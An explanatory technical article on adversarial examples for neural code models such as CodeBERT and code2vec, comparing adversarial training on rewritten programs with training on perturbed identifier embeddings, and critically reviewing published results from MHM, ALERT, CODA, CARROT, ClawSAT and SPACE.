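# Adversarial training on the embeddings of code models, compared with training on transformed programs

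## What are adversarial examples for code models, and what does adversarial training do?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns an answer about it. Some code models estimate whether a function contains a defect. Others retrieve the function that best fits an English query, detect whether two functions do the same job, or give a one-sentence answer to a question about a piece of code. Developers usually pre-train such a model on a large body of unlabelled code, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of labelled examples for the task.

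A code model's answer may change when a programmer renames a variable, even though the program behaves exactly as before. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model errs although the correct answer has stayed the same. Adversarial training, the usual remedy, trains the model on the altered inputs that raise its error most. For code, this can be done in two ways. Discrete adversarial training rewrites the programs themselves. Embedding-space adversarial training leaves the program text unchanged and adds small perturbations to the vectors that represent it inside the model, particularly those for identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and classes.

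The weakness matters even when nobody is attacking. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, a review of 45 papers, point out that a model may miss a security vulnerability simply because a developer follows different naming or coding conventions. An attacker can get a vulnerability past the model more easily, since he can keep trying names until the model misses it.

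### From program text to prediction

The function `av_fft_init` comes from FFmpeg, an open-source audio and video library, and its first line is `FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse)`. Its four-line body reserves memory for a data structure and stores the address in a pointer `s`. It then passes `s` and the two arguments to an initialising function, frees the memory if that function returns a non-zero value, and returns `s`.

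A code model receives this as a string of characters, which a tokenizer splits into sub-words. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, the two models most relevant here, use byte-pair encoding, which keeps common strings whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, give the example of a variable `index2dict`, which becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Similarly, `nbits` might become `n` and `bits`. An identifier can therefore take up several sub-words each time it appears, and `nbits` appears twice, in the first line of the function and in the call to the initialiser.

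Next, a look-up table maps each sub-word to its embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers learned in training. A function with *n* sub-words becomes a matrix of *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of each vector. The model adds information about the position of each sub-word and passes the result to the encoder, a stack of layers that repeatedly mixes the vector at each position with the vectors at the others. For defect detection, a small classifier on top turns the encoder's output into probabilities for "defective" and "not defective", and the label with the higher probability is the prediction.

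Until the look-up, the program is a sequence of symbols, each of which can only be replaced or kept. The look-up turns these symbols into vectors of real numbers, so the rest of the computation is arithmetic, and any entry in the vectors can be changed by a tiny amount.

Most of the evidence on perturbing the embeddings of code comes from two models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both are encoders, which turn a program into vectors suited to classification or search, and both use the architecture of RoBERTa, a language model for ordinary text. CodeBERT, from 2020, was pre-trained to fill in hidden sub-words and to detect sub-words that had been replaced, on a corpus that pairs code with natural-language queries. GraphCodeBERT, from 2021, adds the program's data flow, a graph of how values pass between variables. Its pre-training keeps the first task and replaces the second with two tasks on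 that graph.

### One function, two answers

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, use the function `av_fft_init` to illustrate an adversarial example. CodeBERT classifies the original function as defective. They then rename `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, both times each appears, with no other changes. CodeBERT now classifies the function as not defective, even though a compiler would produce an equivalent program.

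Han and colleagues describe the defect as a possible dangling pointer, a pointer to memory already freed. This fits poorly with FFmpeg's documentation, according to which `av_freep` frees the memory and also sets the pointer to `NULL`. The label may have another basis, or it may be wrong. Either way, at least one of CodeBERT's two answers is wrong, because the two functions behave identically and so must be both defective or both sound.

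A code model has good reason to use names, because programmers choose them to tell other people what the code is for, and a model trained on that code learns the same clues. A variable called `buffer` is useful evidence about a function, though it can mislead. But a model's prediction shouldn't depend on names when the program's behaviour should determine the answer.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for an adversarial example in a classification task: the model's answer must change from right to wrong, the code must still follow the syntax of its language, and it must still do exactly the same thing. The last two conditions have no close counterpart for images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see and still have an image. Changing a few arbitrary characters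 in a program will usually stop it from compiling.

### Rewrites that keep the behaviour

A semantics-preserving transformation is a rewrite that changes the text of a program but not its behaviour. Three simple kinds recur throughout the literature:

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `int sum = a + b; return sum;` | `int q7 = a + b; return q7;` |
| Dead-code insertion | `return sum;` | `int unused; return sum;` |
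| Equivalent loop | `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s += v[i];` | `i = 0; while (i < n) { s += v[i]; i++; }` |

Small edits like these can be enough to change a model's prediction. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, an earlier model that predicts function names, and chose in advance the wrong names they wanted it to predict. For a short sorting function, it originally predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97%. When they instead kept the original names and declared one unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, it predicted "escape" with a probability that rounds to 100%.

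CodeBERT correctly classified another sorting function with 96.52% confidence. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) changed the function's `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed two variables to `t` and `len`. CodeBERT then classified it as a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence. Because the loops and the names changed together, the example doesn't show how much each contributed.

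Each rewrite preserves the program's behavior only under certain conditions. When a variable is renamed, the new name must not already be in use, and every occurrence must change. For this reason, Yang and colleagues rename only local variables and skip any that share a name with a field. The `while` version of the loop in the table would behave differently from the original if the body contained a `continue` statement, which would skip `i++`. Researchers are also somewhat loose about what counts as preserving behavior. For example, Du and colleagues include adding a log statement among their transformations, which strictly speaking gives the program new output.

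An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged, and which changes do so depends on the task. For defect detection, identical behaviour is about as good a guarantee of this as one could want. It is a weaker guarantee for authorship attribution, where the model has to identify who wrote a piece of code, because a programmer's naming habits are part of the evidence. The correct answer can also stay the same when the program's behaviour changes. Asgari and colleagues cite work on predicting variable types in which changing an integer constant alters what the program computes but not the correct answer.

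### MHM, ALERT and CODA

To measure robustness, researchers run automatic attacks on a trained model. Three of them come up again and again.

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which renames identifiers by random sampling. It draws a replacement from a large fixed collection of names, then accepts or rejects it partly based on the model's output. The new names can look odd to a human reader, such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in place of `buffer`.

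ALERT, by Yang and colleagues, also renames only variables, but it limits the new names to ones that suit the surrounding code, such as replacing `buffer` with `queue`. A pre-trained model generates candidate names, and a search looks for the combination that most lowers the attacked model's confidence in the correct answer. Four programmers rated the naturalness of the results close to 4 out of 5 for ALERT and about 2 for the original MHM.

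CODA, by Tian and colleagues, changes a program's structure as well as its names. It first finds training programs that are similar to the attacked program but belong to the class the model ranks second for it. It then rewrites the attacked program's loops, branches and calculations, and afterwards renames its identifiers, to make it more like those training programs.

None of the three attacks needs access to the model's weights, and all of them output program text. This differs from the perturbed vectors that the model was trained on, so the attacks are a fair test of whether the training carries over.

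### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Such a test produces two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test programs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked programs on which the attack makes the model err, so lower is better for the defender. The two should be read together, because a model that labeled every program "not defective" would have an ASR of zero but would never detect a defect.

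ASRs from different papers may not be comparable, because papers use different denominators. Suppose a model correctly classifies 640 of 1,000 test programs, a clean accuracy of 64%. Of those 640, 600 contain a local variable that an attack could rename, and the attack flips the model's answer on 300. Yang and colleagues count only correctly classified programs with at least one local variable, which gives an ASR of 300/600, or 50%. Tian and colleagues divide by all correctly classified programs, which gives 300/640, or about 47%. Dividing by the whole test set would give 300/1,000, or 30%.

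Han and colleagues' formula for attack success rate divides by the number of adversarial examples, but it is unclear from the formula whether these include programs the model misclassified before the attack. Their results suggest that they don't, because undefended CodeBERT misclassifies 38.14% of the clean programs in their defect-detection test, while MHM's attack success rate is only 36.12%. Tasks with free-text output need a different definition of success. Du and colleagues count an attack on code summarization as successful when the new summary scores 0 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text.

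How far published figures can diverge is plain from undefended CodeBERT on defect detection:

| Attack | Result in an earlier paper | Result in Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 35.66% (Yang and colleagues, with natural names only) | 36.12% |
| ALERT | 53.62% (Yang and colleagues) | 46.80% |
| CODA | 89.58% (Tian and colleagues) | 44.39% |

The gap for CODA is too wide to come from rounding or chance, and the stated denominators do not obviously explain it either. It may come from differences in fine-tuning, attack settings or the choice of test programs. A drop in attack success rate is much more informative within one paper, where the defended and undefended models are tested against the same attack under the same rules, than across papers.

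Clean accuracy also varies by task. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, CodeBERT reached 96.97% on clone detection (deciding whether two functions are equivalent), but only 63.76% on defect detection, using functions from FFmpeg and the emulator Qemu. Defect detection is a yes-or-no question, so the model has plenty of room to improve even without an attack.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training programs small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* error small. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, state this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. With the set of permitted changes written out, it reads:

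$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{A\in\mathcal{T}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(A(X)),\,y\big)\right]$$

- $X$ is a program and $y$ its correct label, for instance "defective".
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs come, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. In practice this is an average over the training set.
- $f_{\theta}$ is the model, and $\theta$ stands for all its trainable weights.
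- $A$ is one change to the program, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes that the trainer permits.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

The inner maximum is computed first. Suppose a function is labelled "defective" and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. If the model gives 0.9 for the original text, 0.8 after one renaming and 0.2 after another, the losses are about 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61. The inner maximum selects the renaming with a loss of 1.61, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search then starts again, because a different renaming may be the worst under the new weights. Training on randomly renamed copies would take less computation, but most random copies resemble the harmless renaming with a loss of 0.22, so the model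 would learn little from them about the harmful one.

The form of the training depends on $\mathcal{T}$. In discrete adversarial training, $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of semantics-preserving transformations, so the inner maximum runs over real programs, which matches what an attacker can do. This maximum is awkward to compute because the quickest way to find a maximum in a neural network is to follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and this requires inputs that can change in small steps. A sub-word enters the model as an index into a table, and there is no entry between 500 and 501. Yefet and colleagues note that differentiating the loss with respect to such an input yields only zeros.

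Behind the look-up table the obstacle disappears. Li and colleagues therefore put the change there:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(\phi(X)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\phi(X)$ is the matrix of embeddings, $\delta$ is a matrix of the same size that training adds to it, and $f_{\theta}$ now stands for the part of the model after the look-up. The Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$, and the bound $\epsilon$ keeps this norm small. A few steps along the gradient approximate the worst $\delta$ well, and no program has to be rewritten, parsed or checked. SPACE, which Li and colleagues build on this formula, perturbs only identifiers.

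The drawback is that $\phi(X)+\delta$ is generally not the embedding of any program. Its rows lie between the entries of the embedding table, at points that match no sub-word and that an attacker who submits source code cannot reach. Whether the inner maximum can range over vectors instead of programs depends on whether a model that has learned to withstand these points also withstands the renamed functions an attacker could write.

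## Why is it hard to train a model on transformed programs?

Discrete adversarial training has to find the rewritten version of each training program that the model handles worst, and has to search again whenever the weights change. There are far too many versions to try them all. For images, the gradient makes a similar search quick, but programs are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient from one program to another. Researchers have found several ways around this, which take very different amounts of computation.

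### Counting the programs

The FFmpeg function `av_fft_init` has three variables that an attacker could rename: `nbits`, `inverse` and `s`. Suppose the new names come from a vocabulary of 15,000 entries, the size that Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, used for their models' input. There are then about 15,000³, or 3.4 trillion, renamed versions of this one small function. A model that processed 1,000 of them per second would need 107 years. In general, $m$ identifiers with $V$ candidate names each give

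$$V(V-1)\cdots(V-m+1)\;\approx\;V^m$$

programs, where the factors shrink slightly because two variables can't share a name. Ten identifiers and 15,000 names give about 6 × 10⁴¹ programs. A shorter list of names helps less than one might hope: with 50 names per variable, ten variables still give about 10¹⁷.

The name for `nbits` that raises the loss most may depend on what `inverse` is called, because the encoder mixes information from all positions. Searching for each variable's worst name separately would take only 45,000 trials for `av_fft_init`, but it may not find the worst combination.

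Other transformations multiply the count further. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight transformations, including three kinds of renaming, inserting a print statement and wrapping the function in a `try`/`catch` block. An attacker who applies five in a row has 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences to choose from. For all but one of these sequences, the attacker must also choose at least one name or string.

They also prove that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. However, the proof relies on an artificial transformation that changes the values in a program's assignments, and it allows extremely long sequences, so it doesn't show that the problem is this hard for renaming alone.

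### Why there is no gradient between programs

No program lies halfway between one that uses the name `nbits` and one that uses `mp3`. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), which introduces a framework called CARROT, points out that a gradient step from the embedding of `nbits` will probably end at a vector that matches no valid token. A trainer could then choose the real name nearest to that vector, but Yefet and colleagues object that this name may not be a good choice, since it may lie in quite a different direction from the step.

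Insertions and deletions are even harder. A print statement that isn't in the program has no embedding, so there is no gradient to compute for it. CARROT therefore uses gradients only to rename identifiers, and inserts or deletes statements at random.

Another difficulty is that most transformations work on the program's abstract syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, while the model reads sub-words or some other encoding. For every candidate, the trainer has to call an external tool to transform the tree and then convert the result back into the model's format. The trainer can't compute derivatives through that tool.

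### Picking a new name by gradient

Yefet and colleagues obtain a usable gradient by representing a name as a one-hot vector instead of an index. The vector has $V$ numbers, with a 1 at the position of the current name and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives the same embedding as looking up the index, but the multiplication has a derivative.

Let $E_i$ be the embedding of the current name, $E_j$ that of a candidate, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's embedding, summed over all its occurrences. The derivative for entry $j$ of the one-hot vector is $E_j \cdot g$, so renaming the variable from $i$ to $j$ changes the loss by approximately

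$$(E_j - E_i)\cdot g .$$

A single gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every name in the vocabulary. Here is an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings and $g = (2, -1)$:

| New name | $E_j - E_i$ | Estimated rise in loss | Rise per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | −0.32 |
| `idx` | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| `mp3` | (0.7, 0.1) | 1.3 | 1.84 |

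DAMP, the attack by Yefet and colleagues, would choose `mp3`, which has the largest estimated rise in loss. CARROT divides the estimated rise by the distance and would put `idx` first. A more distant name can raise the loss more, but the estimate assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, and this assumption becomes less reliable as the distance grows. Both methods therefore run the model on the renamed program to check the estimate.

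When DAMP attacks code2vec, it keeps the two best names at each step and takes up to two steps. Only 6.0% of code2vec's correct predictions stayed correct, compared with 34.1% after the same number of trials with random names. The attack is fairly easy on code2vec because its vocabulary contains whole variable names. In CodeBERT, a new name may have more sub-words than the old one, which changes the length of the input, and the formula doesn't cover that.

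Yefet and colleagues then compared several defences for code2vec. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (how much of the predicted name is correct) with recall (how much of the correct name the model predicts).

| Defence | F1 without attack | Correct predictions surviving a renaming | Surviving an unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Hide variable names at test time | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
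| Hide variable names in training and testing | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Hide one name if it is an outlier | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 6.6% | 31.1% |

For each program, adversarial training with DAMP adds the ordinary loss to the loss on a version that one step of DAMP has renamed. This makes training about three times slower. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains normally and then makes one pass over only adversarial versions, did worse on every measure.

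The outlier filter finds the variable whose embedding lies furthest from the average of the other names and literals, and hides that variable if the distance exceeds a threshold. It seems to defend against renaming better than adversarial training does, and it needs no retraining. But the experiment assumes that the attacker has no access to the filter. An attacker who knew about it could search only among names that pass it.

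The F1 scores come from a test set that contains only programs the undefended model classified correctly, so that model scores 100 by construction and no defence can score higher. The test set leaves out any program that a defended model would classify correctly but the undefended model got wrong. The apparent loss of 5 points from adversarial training is therefore an upper bound on the real loss, or close to it, and the real change might even be a gain.

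### Program sketches

Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search into two parts: they list the transformations exhaustively and leave only the names to the gradient. The link between the two is the program sketch, a program with holes in it. A sketch of `if (x > 0) y = false` might be `if (HOLE1 > 0) HOLE2 = false`. The training works as follows:

1. Before training, they apply each transformation to every program and leave a hole where there is a name or string to choose. The `try`/`catch` transformation, for instance, leaves a hole for the name of the exception variable.
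2. During training, they put a temporary token into the hole, calculate the one-hot gradient, average it over the places where the hole occurs, and fill in the name with the highest value. Different holes must receive different names.
3. They compare the losses that the transformations produce, and train on the worst transformation and the original program together, with a weight of 0.6 on the transformed program and 0.4 on the original.

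The syntax-tree work is therefore done once, in advance. Using gradients to fill the holes is worth the effort because it produces stronger attacks. For code2seq, a model that reads paths through the syntax tree, renaming a parameter at random lowered F1 by 0.3 points, while using gradients to choose the new name lowered it by 4.7 points.

Even so, the full min-max procedure was too slow. They trained with only one transformation at a time, and they chose the worst transformation for a whole batch rather than for each program. They also refreshed the names in the holes only once per epoch (one pass through the training set), or every second epoch for code2seq. Filling the holes in 200,000 sketches took about 120 minutes with code2seq. At that speed, refreshing eight sketches for each of their 150,000 training programs would take about 12 hours.

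The task was to predict a function's name from its body. The other model, seq2seq, is a recurrent network that reads the program as a sequence of tokens. Each cell below gives F1 after ordinary training and then after adversarial training:

| Dataset | seq2seq, clean | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, clean | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 37.8 → 40.7 | 23.3 → 32.0 | 41.4 → 43.6 | 24.6 → 31.6 |
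| CodeSearchNet Java | 32.3 → 37.8 | 17.2 → 32.8 | 39.2 → 40.6 | 19.6 → 27.5 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 28.9 → 36.2 | 16.2 → 32.2 | 37.4 → 37.3 | 21.0 → 23.8 |
| Py150 | 34.3 → 41.8 | 22.0 → 37.1 | 39.7 → 40.2 | 23.7 → 29.5 |

Clean F1 rises in seven of the eight cases and falls by 0.1 in the other. Choosing names with the gradient contributes little to this gain. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues filled the holes with random names, clean F1 was nearly as high, and in three cases slightly higher. More varied training data probably explains most of the gain, and the effect might be smaller on the full datasets, which each contain more than 400,000 training functions. Choosing names with the gradient does help under attack, where seq2seq on Java-small reaches 32.0, compared with 27.5 for random names.

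Code2seq gains less robustness than seq2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because a single transformation can alter many paths through the syntax tree.

Training on single transformations also gave some protection against longer sequences. On CodeSearchNet Java, an attack with five transformations reduced the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but the adversarially trained model's only from 37.8 to 29.7. This attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences for each program. Trying 50 reduced the adversarially trained model's score to 27.4, so 29.7 somewhat overstates its robustness, though each additional ten sequences lowered the score by less than the previous ten.

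### Abstaining, and discarding most of the program

Another strategy is to limit the parts of a program where an attacker's changes can affect a prediction. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) studies models that predict the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. It argues that adversarial training alone does badly on code because a typical model reads the whole program, so a change anywhere can affect every prediction.

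Their experiments support this. They tried 20 modifications of each example during training and 1,300 during testing. They measured robustness as the share of all examples on which no attempted modification produced a wrong answer. Across five model designs, adversarial training raised robustness by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

They therefore let the model abstain when it is uncertain, which is easier to learn than answering every question correctly. They also give it only an abstraction of the program, which contains the parts that matter for the prediction. To predict what type `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` returns, for example, it may be enough to know that this is a call to `parseInt` with two arguments. Renaming `hex` to `color` then doesn't affect the prediction, because the abstraction leaves out the name.

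To find the abstraction, Bielik and Vechev represent the program as a graph and use the gradient to measure how relevant each node is to the prediction. An optimiser then removes as many edges as it can while keeping a path from every relevant node to the place where the model makes its prediction. The rule for keeping an edge depends only on the type of the edge and the types of its two end nodes, because an attacker could attack a rule that depended on the whole program.

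A single model of this kind abstains on most examples, so the method trains a series of models, each on the examples that its predecessors left unanswered, and adds the answers found so far to the program as extra information. With a target accuracy of 100%, a series of seven GNT models (GNT is a graph version of the transformer) answered about 30% of the questions, with 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness. The robustness figure is less impressive than it looks, because abstaining counts as robust and a model that never answered would score 100%.

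The fairer comparison includes a final model that has to answer the remaining questions. For a gated graph neural network (GGNN), accuracy rose from 86.7% under ordinary training to 87.7%, and robustness from 52.1% to 67.0%. For GNT, robustness rose from 47.4% to 62.3%, but accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.6%. The method can therefore improve both accuracy and robustness, but not reliably. The models also have to be trained one after another, and Bielik and Vechev estimate that ten models take ten times as long as one.

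### Coding styles and hill climbing

RoPGen, which Li, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains models to identify a program's author even when an attacker disguises their own coding style or imitates someone else's. It rewrites training programs in both ways and keeps the true author as the label, so the model has to find habits that are hard to fake. The rewrites follow rules and the styles of other authors, so RoPGen does not need to search for those with the highest loss. It also combines the gradients of the full network with those of narrower sub-networks taken from it, to make the model learn more varied clues. Li, Chen and colleagues report that RoPGen reduced attack success by 22.8% on average when the attacker wanted the program attributed to a particular wrong author, and by 41.0% when any wrong author would do.

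CARROT searches for harmful rewrites by hill climbing. At each step, it generates a set of equivalent programs, either by renaming an identifier or by inserting and deleting statements that do nothing, such as `if(false);`. The search ends if one of these programs changes the model's answer. Otherwise, CARROT picks the program for which the model gives the correct answer the lowest probability and, provided this is lower than before, continues from that program. Hill climbing can get stuck when no single change helps but two together would, so a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust.

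Gradients speed up the search for adversarial examples. According to *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, CARROT, which uses gradients, needs 2.4 seconds and 192 runs of the model on average to find one, while MHM, which samples new names at random, needs 5.8 seconds and 457 runs. CARROT is fast enough for testing a model but slow for training one, since attacking 150,000 programs once each, one after another, would take 100 hours. CARROT's training therefore adds adversarial programs to the training set only periodically.

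Across three tasks and seven models, including CodeBERT, the training raised robustness to an average of 5.3 times its original level. For one recurrent network that sorts programs by what they do, robustness rose to 13.8 times its original level. These ratios are hard to interpret because robustness can start very low. In defect prediction, for example, the attack reduced the F1 of four undefended models almost to zero. The ratios also don't measure changes in clean accuracy.

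### Adversarial code in pre-training

*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) aims to improve both robustness and clean performance, and changes both stages of training. For pre-training it uses contrastive learning, which teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to different versions of the same program and dissimilar vectors to different programs. An earlier method, ContraCode, creates these versions with random rewrites. *CLAWSAT* adds an adversarial version by picking a random place in the program and choosing the token there that moves the program's vector furthest from the original. The encoder then learns to bring the two vectors back together. This requires no labels because the adversarial change is chosen to separate the vectors of two versions of one program, not to produce a wrong answer.

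On its own, this helps. When the encoder was frozen and only the part that writes summaries of Python functions was trained, F1 under attack was 19.05, compared with 15.47 for ContraCode, while clean F1 was practically the same. But ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model overwrote much of what the encoder had learned, and the advantage under attack shrank from 3.58 points to 1.00.

Their remedy is staggered adversarial training, which generates adversarial programs less often. Standard adversarial training attacks the model in every batch. The staggered version trains for a whole epoch on the original programs, then attacks the model and trains on the resulting adversarial programs. These are the results for Python summarisation:

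| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean F1 | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 33.33 | 26.16 |
| None | Adversarial | 33.03 | 32.20 |
| ContraCode | Ordinary | 36.28 | 28.97 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.01 | 39.80 |
| Adversarial versions | Adversarial, every batch | 32.97 | 32.65 |
| Adversarial versions | Staggered (ClawSAT) | 42.12 | 40.70 |

ClawSAT scores 5.84 points higher than ContraCode with ordinary fine-tuning on clean programs, and 11.73 points higher under attack. Most of this gain comes from the staggered training schedule, which improves ContraCode by 4.73 and 10.83 points. ClawSAT's new pre-training adds about one point to each.

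The improvement also depends heavily on the task. The clean gain over ContraCode is 0.40 points for Java summarisation and 1.10 points for Python code completion. For Java clone detection, the gains are under half a point with or without an attack. The clean gain for Python summarisation drops to 1.46 points when a transformer replaces the recurrent network.

The staggered schedule is also a possible confound, because each epoch has two passes, one over the original programs and one over the adversarial ones. All the models had ten epochs of fine-tuning, so the staggered ones received about twice as many updates as those with ordinary fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues say that ten epochs were enough for practical convergence, which makes the extra updates less of a concern. Still, a control model trained on randomly renamed programs in its second pass would have been useful, because random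 names did well in the experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

The schedule may also explain why the two papers disagree. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that adversarial training usually raises clean F1. Jia and colleagues used what they describe as the same method on models without pre-training, and clean F1 fell on all four of their tasks, by 0.30 to 1.32 points. To save time, Ramakrishnan and colleagues refreshed their adversarial names at most once per epoch, which may have helped clean F1, whereas the standard method in *CLAWSAT* apparently refreshes them in every batch.

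### Five ways to use the adversarial programs

Once a trainer has found harmful programs, there is still the question of how to train on them. In 2023 Li, Huang and colleagues compared five answers, on code summarisation and authorship attribution:

- **Direct mixing** adds adversarial programs to the training set and uses the ordinary loss. CARROT's periodic additions are close to this.
- **Composite loss** adds up the loss on the original program and the loss on its adversarial version, as Yefet and colleagues do.
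- **Adversarial fine-tuning** trains normally first and on adversarial programs afterwards.
- **Min-max** training looks for the worst program under the current weights and trains on that alone.
- **Min-max with composite loss** looks for the worst program but keeps the original in the loss as well. The sketch method works this way.

Direct mixing and min-max with composite loss did clearly better than the other methods. More varied adversarial programs also made the models more robust, while the number of fine-tuning epochs had little effect. Both successful methods keep training the model on original programs alongside the adversarial ones, which fits the poor result Yefet and colleagues got from fine-tuning on adversarial programs only. Direct mixing can also work without a compute-heavy search for the worst case, which suggests that such a search isn't always necessary.

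### Do these methods lose clean accuracy?

Li, Wu and Zhao, who proposed SPACE, object that earlier defences either give up clean accuracy for robustness or are impractical. The changes relative to each paper's own baseline are as follows, in percentage points for the first three rows under attack and in points of accuracy or F1 otherwise:

| Training | Change on clean programs | Change under attack |
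|---|---|---|
| Yefet and colleagues, adversarial training | −5.0 (could not rise) | +62.8 |
| Bielik and Vechev, adversarial training alone | −1.3 to −0.6 | +0.2 to +7.0 |
| Bielik and Vechev, full method | −2.7 (GNT), +1.0 (GGNN) | +14.9 for both |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | −0.1 to +7.5 | +2.8 to +16.0 |
| Jia and colleagues, compared with ContraCode | +0.4 to +5.8 | +0.4 to +11.7 |

The criticism about accuracy does not hold in general. ClawSAT improves both numbers on all four of its tasks. It came out in the same year as SPACE, so Li, Wu and Zhao may not have known of it, but the results of Ramakrishnan and colleagues had been public since 2020. The criticism does apply to plain adversarial training as Bielik and Vechev ran it, which slightly lowered every model's accuracy.

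It is less clear what these figures imply for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The largest clean gains come from recurrent networks with modest pre-training or none. A model already pre-trained on a large body of code may have less to learn from additional versions of its training programs, as ClawSAT's smaller improvement with a transformer also suggests.

The complaint that these methods are impractical is stronger, but it is too harsh, since several groups have run them on hundreds of thousands of functions. Each method limits its search to save effort, whether by using a single transformation, rarely refreshing the names or following only the most promising candidate. The methods also need software for each language that can rewrite programs without breaking them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed one tool for Java and another for Python, and would need a third to train the same model on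 C.

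## How are embeddings perturbed without changing what the program means?

Researchers first developed embedding-space adversarial training for ordinary text, mainly to make classifiers more accurate. SPACE adapts it to code by imitating variable renaming. It perturbs only the embeddings of names, and it perturbs every occurrence of a name in the same way.

### Perturbing the words of a film review

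Ordinary text is discrete, like code, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the embeddings instead of the words in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. In their main experiment, a recurrent network classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings of all its words and moved the embeddings a fixed distance in that direction. They then trained the network on the sum of the losses for the original and perturbed reviews.

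This lowered the error rate on all five of their datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random perturbations | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 7.20% | 6.21% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | – | 5.61% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | – | 7.12% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 17.9% | – | 16.8% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 0.90% | 0.85% | 0.79% |

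Random perturbations helped much less, because in a space with many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each embedded as 256 numbers, which gives about 61,000 dimensions. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√61,000, or 0.004, in magnitude. A small random perturbation therefore changes the loss about 0.4% as much as one of the same length along the gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

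A variant called virtual adversarial training did even better on IMDB, with an error rate of 5.91%. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, so it can also train on unlabelled reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, it raised the error rate to 19.1%.

Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. After ordinary training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since the two words occur in similar sentences, but after adversarial training it was the 19th nearest. Keeping words with opposite meanings far apart helps the network classify reviews correctly when their word embeddings are shifted slightly.

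A network can also resist such perturbations in a less useful way, by making all its embeddings longer so that a perturbation of a fixed size matters less. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. FreeLB, the later method that SPACE builds on, omits this rescaling, though the embeddings probably have little time to grow during a short fine-tuning run.

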